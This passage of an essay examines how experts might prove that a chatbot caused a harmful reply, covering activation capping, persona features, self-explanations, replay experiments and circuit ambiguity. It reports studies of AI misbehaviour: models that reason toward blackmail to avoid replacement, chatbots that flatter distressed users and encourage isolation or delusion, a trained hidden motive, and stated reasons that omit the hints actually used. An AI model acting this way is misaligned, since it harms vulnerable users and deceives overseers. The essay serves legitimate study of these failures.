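a ← a − v × min(a·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and a·v is the current reading. If τ is 5 and the reading is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the reading to 5. If the reading is 6, the formula changes nothing. In the two models reported, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harm, without reducing performance on four tests of ability.

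One of Lu and colleagues' case studies resembles R. A simulated user told Qwen 3 32B about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. As the model drifted, its replies encouraged the withdrawal and presented the model as the user's only companion. When they replayed the same user messages with capping, the model still offered support but directed the user towards other people.

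This is good evidence that the state affects how such conversations go, but weaker evidence about any single reply, because the cap applied to every token from the start. By the late turns, the earlier replies in the context were also different, and they may have caused much of the change in the later ones. To test R, an expert would have to keep the recorded 59 messages fixed and cap only turn 60.

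A remedy also need not reverse the cause. Aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin, and a cap might likewise prevent discouraging replies whatever produced them. The expert would have to show that the reading had left its usual range before R and that returning it to that range was enough to change the reply. Capping suits this test better than subtracting a large multiple of a vector, which can push the model into the opposite state. Lu and colleagues set τ at about the average reading for ordinary assistant replies, but they chose that level because it best balanced safety and ability, and the parties could disagree about what counts as usual.

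Drift would also need an explanation. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. So the user's message at turn 59 may have affected the model's state at turn 60 more than any gradual drift over the evening. A developer could argue from this that the user put the model in that state. The family could answer, from the same reading of the model's state, that people in distress will predictably send such messages and that the developer should have built a chatbot that stays in its role when they do.

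Capping may be more useful to the family as evidence about the chatbot's design, because it is a missing safeguard that reduced harmful replies in tests. But Lu and colleagues used simulated users and no frontier models, and the conversations in which their models drifted had no system prompt. They also describe building such a cap into a product as an open challenge.

### Connecting the state to training

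A state that explains R helps the family more if they can show that the developer's training produced it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give the best demonstration that this is possible. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o further on sets of 6,000 requests with bad answers in one narrow subject, such as health or car maintenance. These models also gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions.

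To find out what had changed, they took these steps:

1. Split the activations into 2.1 million features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active features at a time.
2. Run the original and retrained models on 44 test prompts and rank the features by how much their activity had risen.
3. Steer with the top 1,000 features and keep the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour.
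4. Interpret those ten by looking at the texts that activate them most.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed them. The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. The rise was already visible when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, a level at which the behavioural test detected no misalignment.

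An expert with both sets of weights could make the same comparison for the invented conversation. If a flattery feature became more active after the developer trained on users' ratings, and suppressing it made replies like R rarer in the new version, the family would have evidence for both links that interpretability can address. This case would be harder than the one Wang and colleagues studied. They point out that they already knew about the bad behaviour, could reproduce it easily, and were studying only a short period of extra training. A commercial update may change many things at once, and R may be a rare reply.

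Finding a flattery direction in the finished model would not show that the developer's later training strengthened it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that usable vectors for traits such as sycophancy appear within the first 0.22 percent of the initial training of OLMo-3, an open model, and still steer the finished chatbot. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended OpenAI's approach to four open models and linked the harmful features to web documents about villains and domination. Most chatbots may therefore contain directions for flattery and cruelty because people write about both. In OLMo-3, the stage that trains on preferred and rejected replies made the sycophancy vector less effective, which is the opposite of what the family alleges about its chatbot. The two versions in dispute would still have to be compared,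 because a general finding about how training affects flattery doesn't show what changed between them.

For the same reason, steering a chatbot to discourage a user from seeking help would prove little. Zeng and colleagues amplified sycophancy and premature reassurance in both open models they tested, though neither model showed much of either by default. This kind of result shows only that the model could produce a reply like R, which the transcript already shows.

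### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can detect only the property that someone thought to look for. Anthropic researchers have tried to remove this limit by translating activations into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the error:

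error = ‖a − rebuilt activation‖²

An activation should be harder to rebuild from a description that leaves out something important. The evaluated versions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced one model's strange replies to their probable source in training. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal state suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, and sometimes before the prompt gave any plausible reason to. The same pattern appeared in five transcripts with five languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data. Retraining without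 the faulty examples would have been a stricter test.

The descriptions are unreliable. They often contain false claims about the text, such as quotations that do not appear in it, though they are more accurate about broad themes than about details. Causal tests have had mixed results. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description and steered the model with the difference, the planned rhyme changed only about half the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with these descriptions and less than 3 percent of the time without them. The descriptions helped a great deal, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. Each description also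 takes hundreds of tokens to produce, so running the method on every token of a long conversation would be impractical.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a related method, in which a model learns to answer plain questions about another model's activations. An expert might ask whether the chatbot had detected that the user was at risk. If the describing model reports that the chatbot was eager to please a lonely person, that might come from the activation or from what such conversations are usually like. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises this problem with tools of this kind but does not resolve it. There is some evidence that the descriptions do more than repeat nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical text yielded three different answers when given to three altered copies of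 a model, each trained to conceal a different word. Anthropic treats the descriptions as leads and tries to confirm them by other methods, and a court would have good reason to ask for the same.

### Asking the model why it wrote R

Pasting the conversation into the chatbot and asking why it responded as it did would be much easier than examining its internal state, but the explanation would be a new output from a new run. The explanation might be that the chatbot was trying to respect the user's wish not to hear about help. However, a language model can produce an equally fluent explanation for a transcript that another model wrote.

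Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence for what it reports. The statement must be about the system that produced it, and it must depend on the state it describes. Šekrst tracked statements about consciousness through 66 checkpoints of initial training, through later training stages, and in about 90,000 generated continuations. Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the initial training text but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used afterwards. None of the models met both conditions, and Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and the subject was consciousness, so the results do not transfer directly to R, but the conditions still apply. If the developer has updated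 the chatbot since that evening, the "I" in "I wrote that because" may refer to a different set of weights from the one that produced the conversation. If the developer has trained the chatbot to apologise, or to deny that it flatters people, an apology or a denial is evidence of that training and not of what happened at turn 60.

Experiments on models' stated reasons give further grounds for doubt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which the correct answer to every example question was the first option. Models followed the pattern but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices. In later experiments, models used hints that researchers had planted in prompts but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The stored note about counsellors could likewise influence R without appearing in any explanation. *LLM Self-Explanations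 Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that rewording could change a model's account of its own state even when that state stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations can differ even between identical runs. Each side's lawyer could therefore keep asking until a helpful answer appeared.

Models have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. The models could report such states accurately, but not consistently. A model trained to predict its own behaviour has also done so better than other models. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models estimate the randomness setting of their own sampling no better than they estimate that of other models.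 It concludes that models can access their own states for some tasks, but neither universally nor reliably. An accurate answer may also come from general knowledge about chatbots. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore tests whether a model's decision and its report about that decision rely on the same internal computation, a test that requires access to the activations.

The most useful self-explanations are those that someone can check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) prompted models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then ran the edited input to see whether it did. The success rate was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. If the chatbot's explanation is that it would have recommended the crisis line without the stored note, a lawyer should not offer that statement as proof, but an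 expert can test it by deleting the note and running turn 60 again.

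## The view that the conversation should be rerun with one thing changed

In counterfactual replay, the rerun is the main evidence. An expert who deletes the stored note and reruns turn 60 to check the chatbot's explanation could skip the explanation. Rerunning the conversation without some act of the developer comes close to applying the but-for test directly. The expert doesn't need to know how the network works inside, just as a drug trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. Jurors can also read the replies themselves.

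Replay avoids some of the problems with tracing. If the note influences the reply by two routes through the network, deleting the note removes its influence through both, so a backup route cannot mask the note's effect. Each run also produces a whole new reply, so the expert can count all the discouraging replies, however the model words them, instead of scoring the exact text of R.

### Running turn 60 four thousand times

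The procedure has six steps:

1. Restore the model version that served the conversation and the full context up to the end of turn 59, including the system prompt and the stored memories.
2. Write down what counts as a reply like R.
3. Generate turn 60 many times with the original sampling settings.
4. Change one factor, leave everything else alone, and generate turn 60 as many times again.
5. Shuffle the two batches together and score every reply without knowing which batch it came from.
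6. Compare the two rates.

Suppose an expert does this for the memory feature and gets these results:

| Memory feature | Replies like R | Rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 240 of 2,000 | 12% | 10.6% to 13.4% |
| Off | 60 of 2,000 | 3% | 2.3% to 3.7% |

The ranges come from the usual formula for a proportion p measured over n runs:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

To calculate the uncertainty in the difference between two batches, the expert adds the two terms under the square root. Here the difference is 9 percentage points, give or take 1.6. The memory feature made a discouraging reply about four times as likely at turn 60, and sampling luck does not plausibly explain a gap that large. It is a separate question what the two rates imply about the one reply the user received.

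How much the expert can learn depends heavily on the number of runs. With 100 runs in each batch and the same rates, the margin of error on the difference would be 7.2 percentage points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 16. With one run in each, there is an 85 percent chance that neither reply would be discouraging, in which case the expert would learn almost nothing. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Thought Branches* that a single sample is not enough to support a causal claim about a model that could have written many other things.

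Most published studies of harmful conversations have not run any one prompt this many times. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) collected one reply for each of 200 combinations of model, history and test message, then five more replies for two of the combinations. In one, all five took the same stance as the original. In the other, four affirmed a user's veiled suicidal thoughts and one hedged. These repeats support the broad pattern, but five matching replies out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 55 percent. One reply per combination made sense for studying how models differ across many situations, but a lawsuit about one reply needs a great many runs of a single situation.

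### The original reply is not the control group

R is in the lawsuit because it was harmful, so almost any rerun will look better than R even if nothing has changed. In the example, 88 percent of the runs with memory on were harmless. A developer might show the jury that its chatbot, given the same 59 messages, now recommends the crisis line, but this would be poor evidence that the chatbot had changed.

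*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the largest replay study so far, used 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. For each user message in an excerpt, the researchers gave the model under test the real transcript up to that message, and the model wrote only the next reply. They returned to the real transcript for the following message, so a new reply never affected a later one. Another model scored the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic affection.

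GPT-4o had written about 64 percent of the original replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, the rate of delusional behaviours fell from 86.2 percent in the originals to 50.3 percent, and the rate of behaviours that facilitate harm fell from 11.7 to 6.7 percent. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had selected the excerpts for being harmful. They also suspect that their replay lacked parts of the original setup, such as system prompts, memories from other conversations and the exact version of the model. Their figures cannot show how much of the drop is due to each explanation.

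An expert in a lawsuit should therefore compare the changed reruns with unchanged ones, and should first check that the unchanged reruns produce replies like R at all. If none appear in 2,000 runs, the true rate in that setup is probably below 0.15 percent. R may have been a very rare reply, or the replay may be missing something that was present in the original conversation. Settings are easy to get wrong because researchers usually replay conversations through an API, the interface developers use to send text to a model, and Nicholls and colleagues warn that models may be configured differently there than in the consumer app. It is also disputed whether anyone can still run the original version.

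### Without the fault, but with what instead?

"One thing changed" leaves open what to change it to. Suppose the expert runs three more batches on the invented conversation:

| What produces turn 60 | Replies like R |
|---|---|
| The chatbot as it was | 12% |
| The same chatbot with memory off | 3% |
| Memory on, with an instruction to disregard old notes about treatment when a user is in distress | 8% |
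| Memory on, with the weights from before the update | 11% |
| Another company's model | 0.5% |

Even if all of these figures were accurate, the parties would still disagree about which one matters. If the family claims that the developer should not have released the memory feature, the fair comparison is between 12 percent and 3 percent. If they claim only that the feature needed a safeguard, the fair comparison is between 12 percent and 8 percent, a much weaker result. The results from the old weights suggest that the update did little, but they reflect every change the developer made between the two versions, not just the heavier training on users' ratings. The comparison with the other company's model makes the developer look worst, but the two models differ in so many ways that it cannot connect R to any particular act.

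The legal question is what effect the culpable conduct had, so the baseline should be based on the claim and preferably fixed before anyone has seen the results. An expert who runs five comparisons and reports the most useful one has the same problem as one who tries 53 probes.

Rerunning the conversation can't test every safeguard. If the family argues that the service should have displayed a warning beside the chat window, the warning would never enter the model's context, so the rate would be 12 percent with or without it. Such a warning affects the user, and a rerun of the model can't show how the user would have responded.

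The stored note and turn 15 might each have been enough alone. To check, the expert would also have to run batches of turn 60 without turn 15, and then without either. This is easy compared with finding two redundant routes inside a network, but someone has to think of running the extra batches.

### Handing the conversation to another model

The New York Times tried swapping the model in August 2025, using the chat history of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who has since sued OpenAI. Over 21 days in May, Brooks had come to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. The newspaper gave excerpts of the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had each write the next reply. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral.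 Here’s how it happens*, DT Next's republication of the article, reports that both models responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the work and had not eaten that day, all three confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

A developer could cite this as evidence that its product was no worse than its competitors'. That might be relevant to whether the developer was at fault, but it does little to settle causation, because three companies can make the same mistake. The test also started from a conversation that ChatGPT had already shaped. Moore and colleagues point out that a model may behave unusually when it continues another model's words, and might never have reached that point in a conversation of its own. The newspaper learned how Claude and Gemini would continue Brooks's conversation,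 but not whether he would have reached the same point if he had started with one of them.

A few months later, a different test gave a plaintiff more to work with. One of Nicholls and colleagues played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. In December 2025 they gave this history to five models, followed by test messages about such things as stopping medication and withdrawing from family. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. Averaged over the different lengths of history, the scores were:

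| Model | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 |

The two safest models show that these replies are avoidable, and Nicholls and colleagues argue that developers of future systems should now have to match them. A developer would answer that both models came out in November and December 2025, so they are weak evidence of what it could have built in time for a conversation that spring. This objection is partly reasonable, but it is weaker for conversations that took place later.

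*DelusionEval* gave every model the same excerpts and found rates of delusional behaviours ranging from 11 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to about 70 percent for one version of Grok 4.20. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Because the rates vary so much, an expert who can choose any model as the baseline can get nearly any result.

### The other fifty-nine messages

The simplest design keeps all 59 recorded messages and regenerates only turn 60. Nobody has to invent user messages, and both batches start from the same conversation history.

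Researchers sometimes trim long conversations. The New York Times supplied fewer than 20 messages of context at a time, from a history of more than 5,000 exchanges. Moore and colleagues also limited their main test to 20 messages, partly so they could remove personal details by hand, but they measured the effect of longer histories separately. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent when it also had the 350 preceding messages.

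An expert who shortens a transcript for convenience could make the chatbot look either safer or more dangerous than it was. In the experiment with Lee, GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all 116 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the history grew, often acknowledging earlier missteps and then directing the user to other people. Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to Gemini in a fresh chat and Gemini told him the chance of its being true was close to zero. Yet a Gemini model that received his ChatGPT transcript went along with the discovery.

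Even with the full transcript, a rerun that deletes the note just before turn 60 keeps the chatbot's 29 earlier replies in the context, along with any influence the note had on them. Deleting turn 15 has the same limit.

Macar and colleagues found this kind of residue in a model's written reasoning. They had a 14-billion-parameter model answer each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a statement that a professor thought the answer was B, and 100 times without it. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each one, they found a piece of reasoning in which the model reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they deleted the hint, supplied the opening sentences of that reasoning, and let the model finish 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they supplied,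 the more often the model gave the hinted answer. No single sentence accounted for most of this effect. The hint had slightly influenced many steps of the reasoning, and that influence remained in the text after the hint was deleted.

The same thing could easily happen in a sixty-turn conversation, even though it isn't a multiple-choice question. The 3 percent in the example is the rate for a chatbot that had the note for 59 turns and lost it just before turn 60. For a chatbot that never had the note, the rate might be 1 percent, or the user might never have reached the question at turn 59. In either case, replaying turn 60 alone would understate the memory feature's effect.

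To capture the full effect, an expert could regenerate every reply from the first turn and keep the user's recorded messages, as Lu and colleagues did when they tested activation capping. But those messages soon stop fitting the new replies. The user might thank the chatbot for a remark or argue with advice that isn't in the rerun.

A model could also play the user. *The chatbot delusion crisis*, an article on MIT Media Lab's site, describes a team that simulated more than 2,000 scenarios from 18 publicly reported cases. A colleague trained in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility. Simulation suited the team's aim of mapping the kinds of harm that can arise. But a lawsuit concerns one person, and a simulated version of that person would contain the expert's assumptions about them. Nicholls and colleagues also doubt that a language model can authentically reproduce a user in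 crisis, which is one reason a researcher played Lee. A human actor would also struggle to reproduce a real user whose choices are in dispute.

Replaying only turn 60 is the most defensible of these designs, because everything except the changed factor comes from the record. An expert could also regenerate the full conversation and report a second figure. If memory raises the rate in both designs, the choice between them matters less.

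### Models that reason before they reply

Some chatbots reason in writing before they reply, often where the user cannot read it. A replay has to regenerate this reasoning too, because keeping the recorded version would largely determine the reply. But the recorded reasoning may also be evidence itself. If the developer's logs showed that the chatbot wrote "This user wants someone who agrees with them" just before R, the family's lawyer would surely read that sentence to the jury.

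Resampling can test whether such a sentence affected the outcome. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They cut each piece off before a given sentence, generated the rest 100 times, and compared the outcomes.

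A deleted idea often came back a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until it stayed away, and measured the effect only in runs where it never appeared. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. The researchers do not treat this as proof that self-preservation played no part, because the text might not show everything that happens inside the network. Even so, the most alarming line a lawyer can quote from a log may have had no effect on the reply.

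The wording of a replacement also matters. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other contexts had little effect, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point in its own reasoning had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. If a developer's expert inserts a stiff cautionary line into the reasoning before R and the reply stays the same, the line may have been too unlike anything the model would write.

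The model's written reasoning can also help show how a factor has its effect, which replay leaves out. In another experiment, the same researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for the name, and generated 500 decisions for each version. On average, differences in the written reasoning accounted for 77.5 percent of the gap in interview decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a white man. The researchers had to choose résumés on which the model's decisions varied, because resampling reveals little when every run ends the same way.

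### Who decides what counts as a reply like R

At two minutes each, reading 4,000 replies would take a person 133 hours. Experts will be inclined to use another language model, and its errors are not included in the margins above. If s is the share of R-type replies that the scorer catches and f is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, then a true rate p appears as:

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

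With s at 0.8 and f at 0.05, a true rate of 12 percent appears as 14 percent, and a true rate of 3 percent appears as about 7 percent. The fourfold difference shrinks to about twofold, and running the model more times will not correct this. The automated judge in *DelusionEval* was 77.9 percent accurate overall when checked against human ratings. That is good enough to rank models over thousands of replies, but the parties in a lawsuit would want people to check a sample from each batch.

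Errors that differ between the batches are more dangerous, because they can create a difference where none exists. The judge in *DelusionEval* received all the messages that preceded each reply. In the memory experiment, a judge with that much information would see the note about counsellors in only one batch, and might score the same words more harshly there. Human raters can be influenced in the same way. Those who scored the replies to Lee did not know which model had written them, but they did know how much history it had received. Their scores were consistent, with a reliability of 0.86 out of 1 on the replies that three of them scored. The expert should give scorers the same material for both batches, with the note removed.

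Who does the scoring will also be an issue. OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that the scoring was biased against it if the tools were its own. In October 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the Brooks transcript with classifiers that OpenAI had developed and published as part of research with MIT. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent affirmed the user's uniqueness.

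Adler's analysis covers only the scoring step, though. He didn't rerun the conversation with anything changed, so his percentages describe it but don't identify a cause. OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Running both versions on Brooks's messages and scoring the replies with the same classifiers would turn the analysis into a replay and also test OpenAI's claim of improvement.

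The unit of counting can change the result as much as the scorer can. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of weekly users, but only 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Raicu notes in *About chatbot psychosis*. An expert who replays only turn 60 counts replies, but one who replays the whole conversation has to choose between counting replies and counting conversations. Suppose each of the chatbot's 30 replies had an independent 12 percent chance of being discouraging with memory on and 3 percent with it off. Memory would then quadruple the rate of discouraging replies, but the share of conversations with at least one such reply would rise only from 60 to 98 percent. The developer could use the second measure to describe the same data as a much smaller increase.

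If a developer presents its own scores, the other side will need the scoring instructions and the replies. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for publishing figures on how often its models met its "desired behavior" without describing in detail how it identified the problematic exchanges, and OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable. A family's expert could rescore 4,000 saved replies under a different definition in an afternoon, but could not do so with only a pass rate.

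## The view that no single internal explanation can be picked out

Replay can show that the stored note made replies like R more common, but not what the network did with the note. On this view, an expert cannot use the evidence to single out one explanation of the network's internal steps, because several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. Each side in a lawsuit could then present whichever explanation suited it without its expert saying anything false.

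### 45,543 readings of one tiny network

The clearest demonstration uses a network small enough for researchers to list its possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in more than one way. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first check succeeds. Or it could check whether only input A is 1 and whether only input B is, then output 1 if either check succeeds.

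| A | B | At least one | Both | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual argument for looking inside a network is that nobody can tell from its outputs which of the two methods it uses, because both give the right output every time.

Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in the network, meaning every subset of its units and connections, and ran each one on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they then searched for ways to read its units as logical steps, such as "both inputs are 1", that fitted the activations. They found 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

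They also started from a recipe and searched the network for units that behaved like its steps. For a recipe to pass, changing one of its steps and changing the matching activations had to produce the same output every time. They tried only two recipes, and both passed, with 159 perfect matches in total.

Most of these explanations are incompatible. They cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail but differ on which steps the network takes or where it takes them. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring simpler explanations still left more than one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

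### Does this happen in language models?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from a chatbot. Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models and found a good deal of it.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that some very different ones inevitably give almost the same result. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small differences between these circuits' results do not change the answer.

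*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured how often an expert would run into alternative explanations, which a proof that they exist does not show. It tested models from three families, checking every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would normally report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In the replay example, a reply like R had a 12 percent chance, so the model was far from sure of it, and R may well be a case where alternatives are common. The study also compared two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

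The explanation also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across five models. Circuits made of large components were similar across examples of the same task, but also across different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. An expert who examined R in terms of large components might therefore find parts of the network that contribute to almost everything the model does. An expert who examined individual neurons might find a circuit that they could not confirm using any other conversation.

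Sometimes there are several explanations because the model uses several routes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier research in which multiple circuits in Llama-2 7B produced the answer at the same time. An expert who reported only one of these circuits would identify a real cause but give the court an incomplete account.

Experts also have some freedom in how they translate activations into the steps of an explanation. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which are relatively simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any network can be matched to any algorithm under assumptions they consider reasonable, so even a perfect match would be worthless as evidence.

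Some methods find explanations even where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. In the AI version, a probe applied to a language model with random weights partly succeeded in identifying the sentiment of film reviews.

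Experts can guard against this by running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the real network scores higher than all 20 copies, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. The check takes little computation, and a court could reasonably expect it. But it only rules out explanations that would fit an untrained network just as well, and it does not help to choose among those that remain.

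### A patch can work through an unused route

A successful intervention might seem to settle which explanation is right. An older paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows why it may not. Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is:

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always 0.

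Suppose the input is 1, which gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and an expert wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. Replacing h₃ with its value from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The expert could also patch along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Their average is 0.5 in the original run and 2.5 in the run on 5, so this patch adds 2 to each of them. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5.

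The second patch works perfectly even though that direction had no part in the original computation. It works because h₁ varies with the input, and the patch carries some of that variation to h₂, which never varies in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and that John then handed some milk to someone, the model correctly completes it with "Mary". The researchers searched one layer for a direction that would make the model favour the wrong name. Earlier research had found that this layer contributed little, and swapping all of its activations did not weaken the model's preference for the right name. Swapping only along the direction they found cut that preference by 47 percent, measured in log-odds, but the reduction was only 13.5 percent after they removed the part of the direction that does not affect the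 rest of the network. A direction in another part of the network, where earlier work had located the relevant signal, kept most of its effect under the same check.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. They calculated that h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal, would also fail the check, because patching with only the part that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5. If the expert rescales that part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, h₃ passes with an output of 5, but so does the unused direction. Either way, the check does not favour h₃. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this small example, because an equally valid description of the hidden layer would swap the two directions' roles.

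Wu and colleagues also found the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, whereas patches in their own work often produced the predicted answer about 85 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure log-odds because several components may jointly produce an answer, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

In a case about R, an expert who searches for a direction that turns R into an encouraging reply may find one whether or not the model used it that evening. Finding one would show a way to prevent R, but not what caused it.

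### Explanations between opponents

Researchers debugging a model have good reason to discard a bad explanation, but a party to a lawsuit may want to keep it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) made this distinction in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, before chatbots were widespread. Their standard example is a bank that has to explain why it refused someone a loan. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has an incentive to offer one that is hard to contest.

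They showed that the bank would have many explanations to choose from. Four standard methods gave markedly different explanations of one model's prediction about one person. One method attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of 12 characteristics, while another attributed the largest share to the ninth. In a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher" for each person, with no principled way to choose among them.

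These models classified people from a table of facts, and the bank controlled both the model and the explanation. In a lawsuit, the other side can hire its own expert to present the explanations the first expert left out. This makes the problem less severe than in the loan example, but only if both experts can run the same analyses, and in the case about R, the developer holds the weights.

Later work describes more deliberate manipulation. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a company could build a substitute model that closely matches an unfair model's outputs but produces fair-looking explanations. This remains possible even if everyone can see the real model's predictions, as long as auditors rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives a simpler example of an explanation that shifts blame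 away from the AI by omitting a vehicle's delayed braking system. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that after-the-fact explanations are still valuable in medicine, but doctors and the companies that supply their software mostly want the same thing.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

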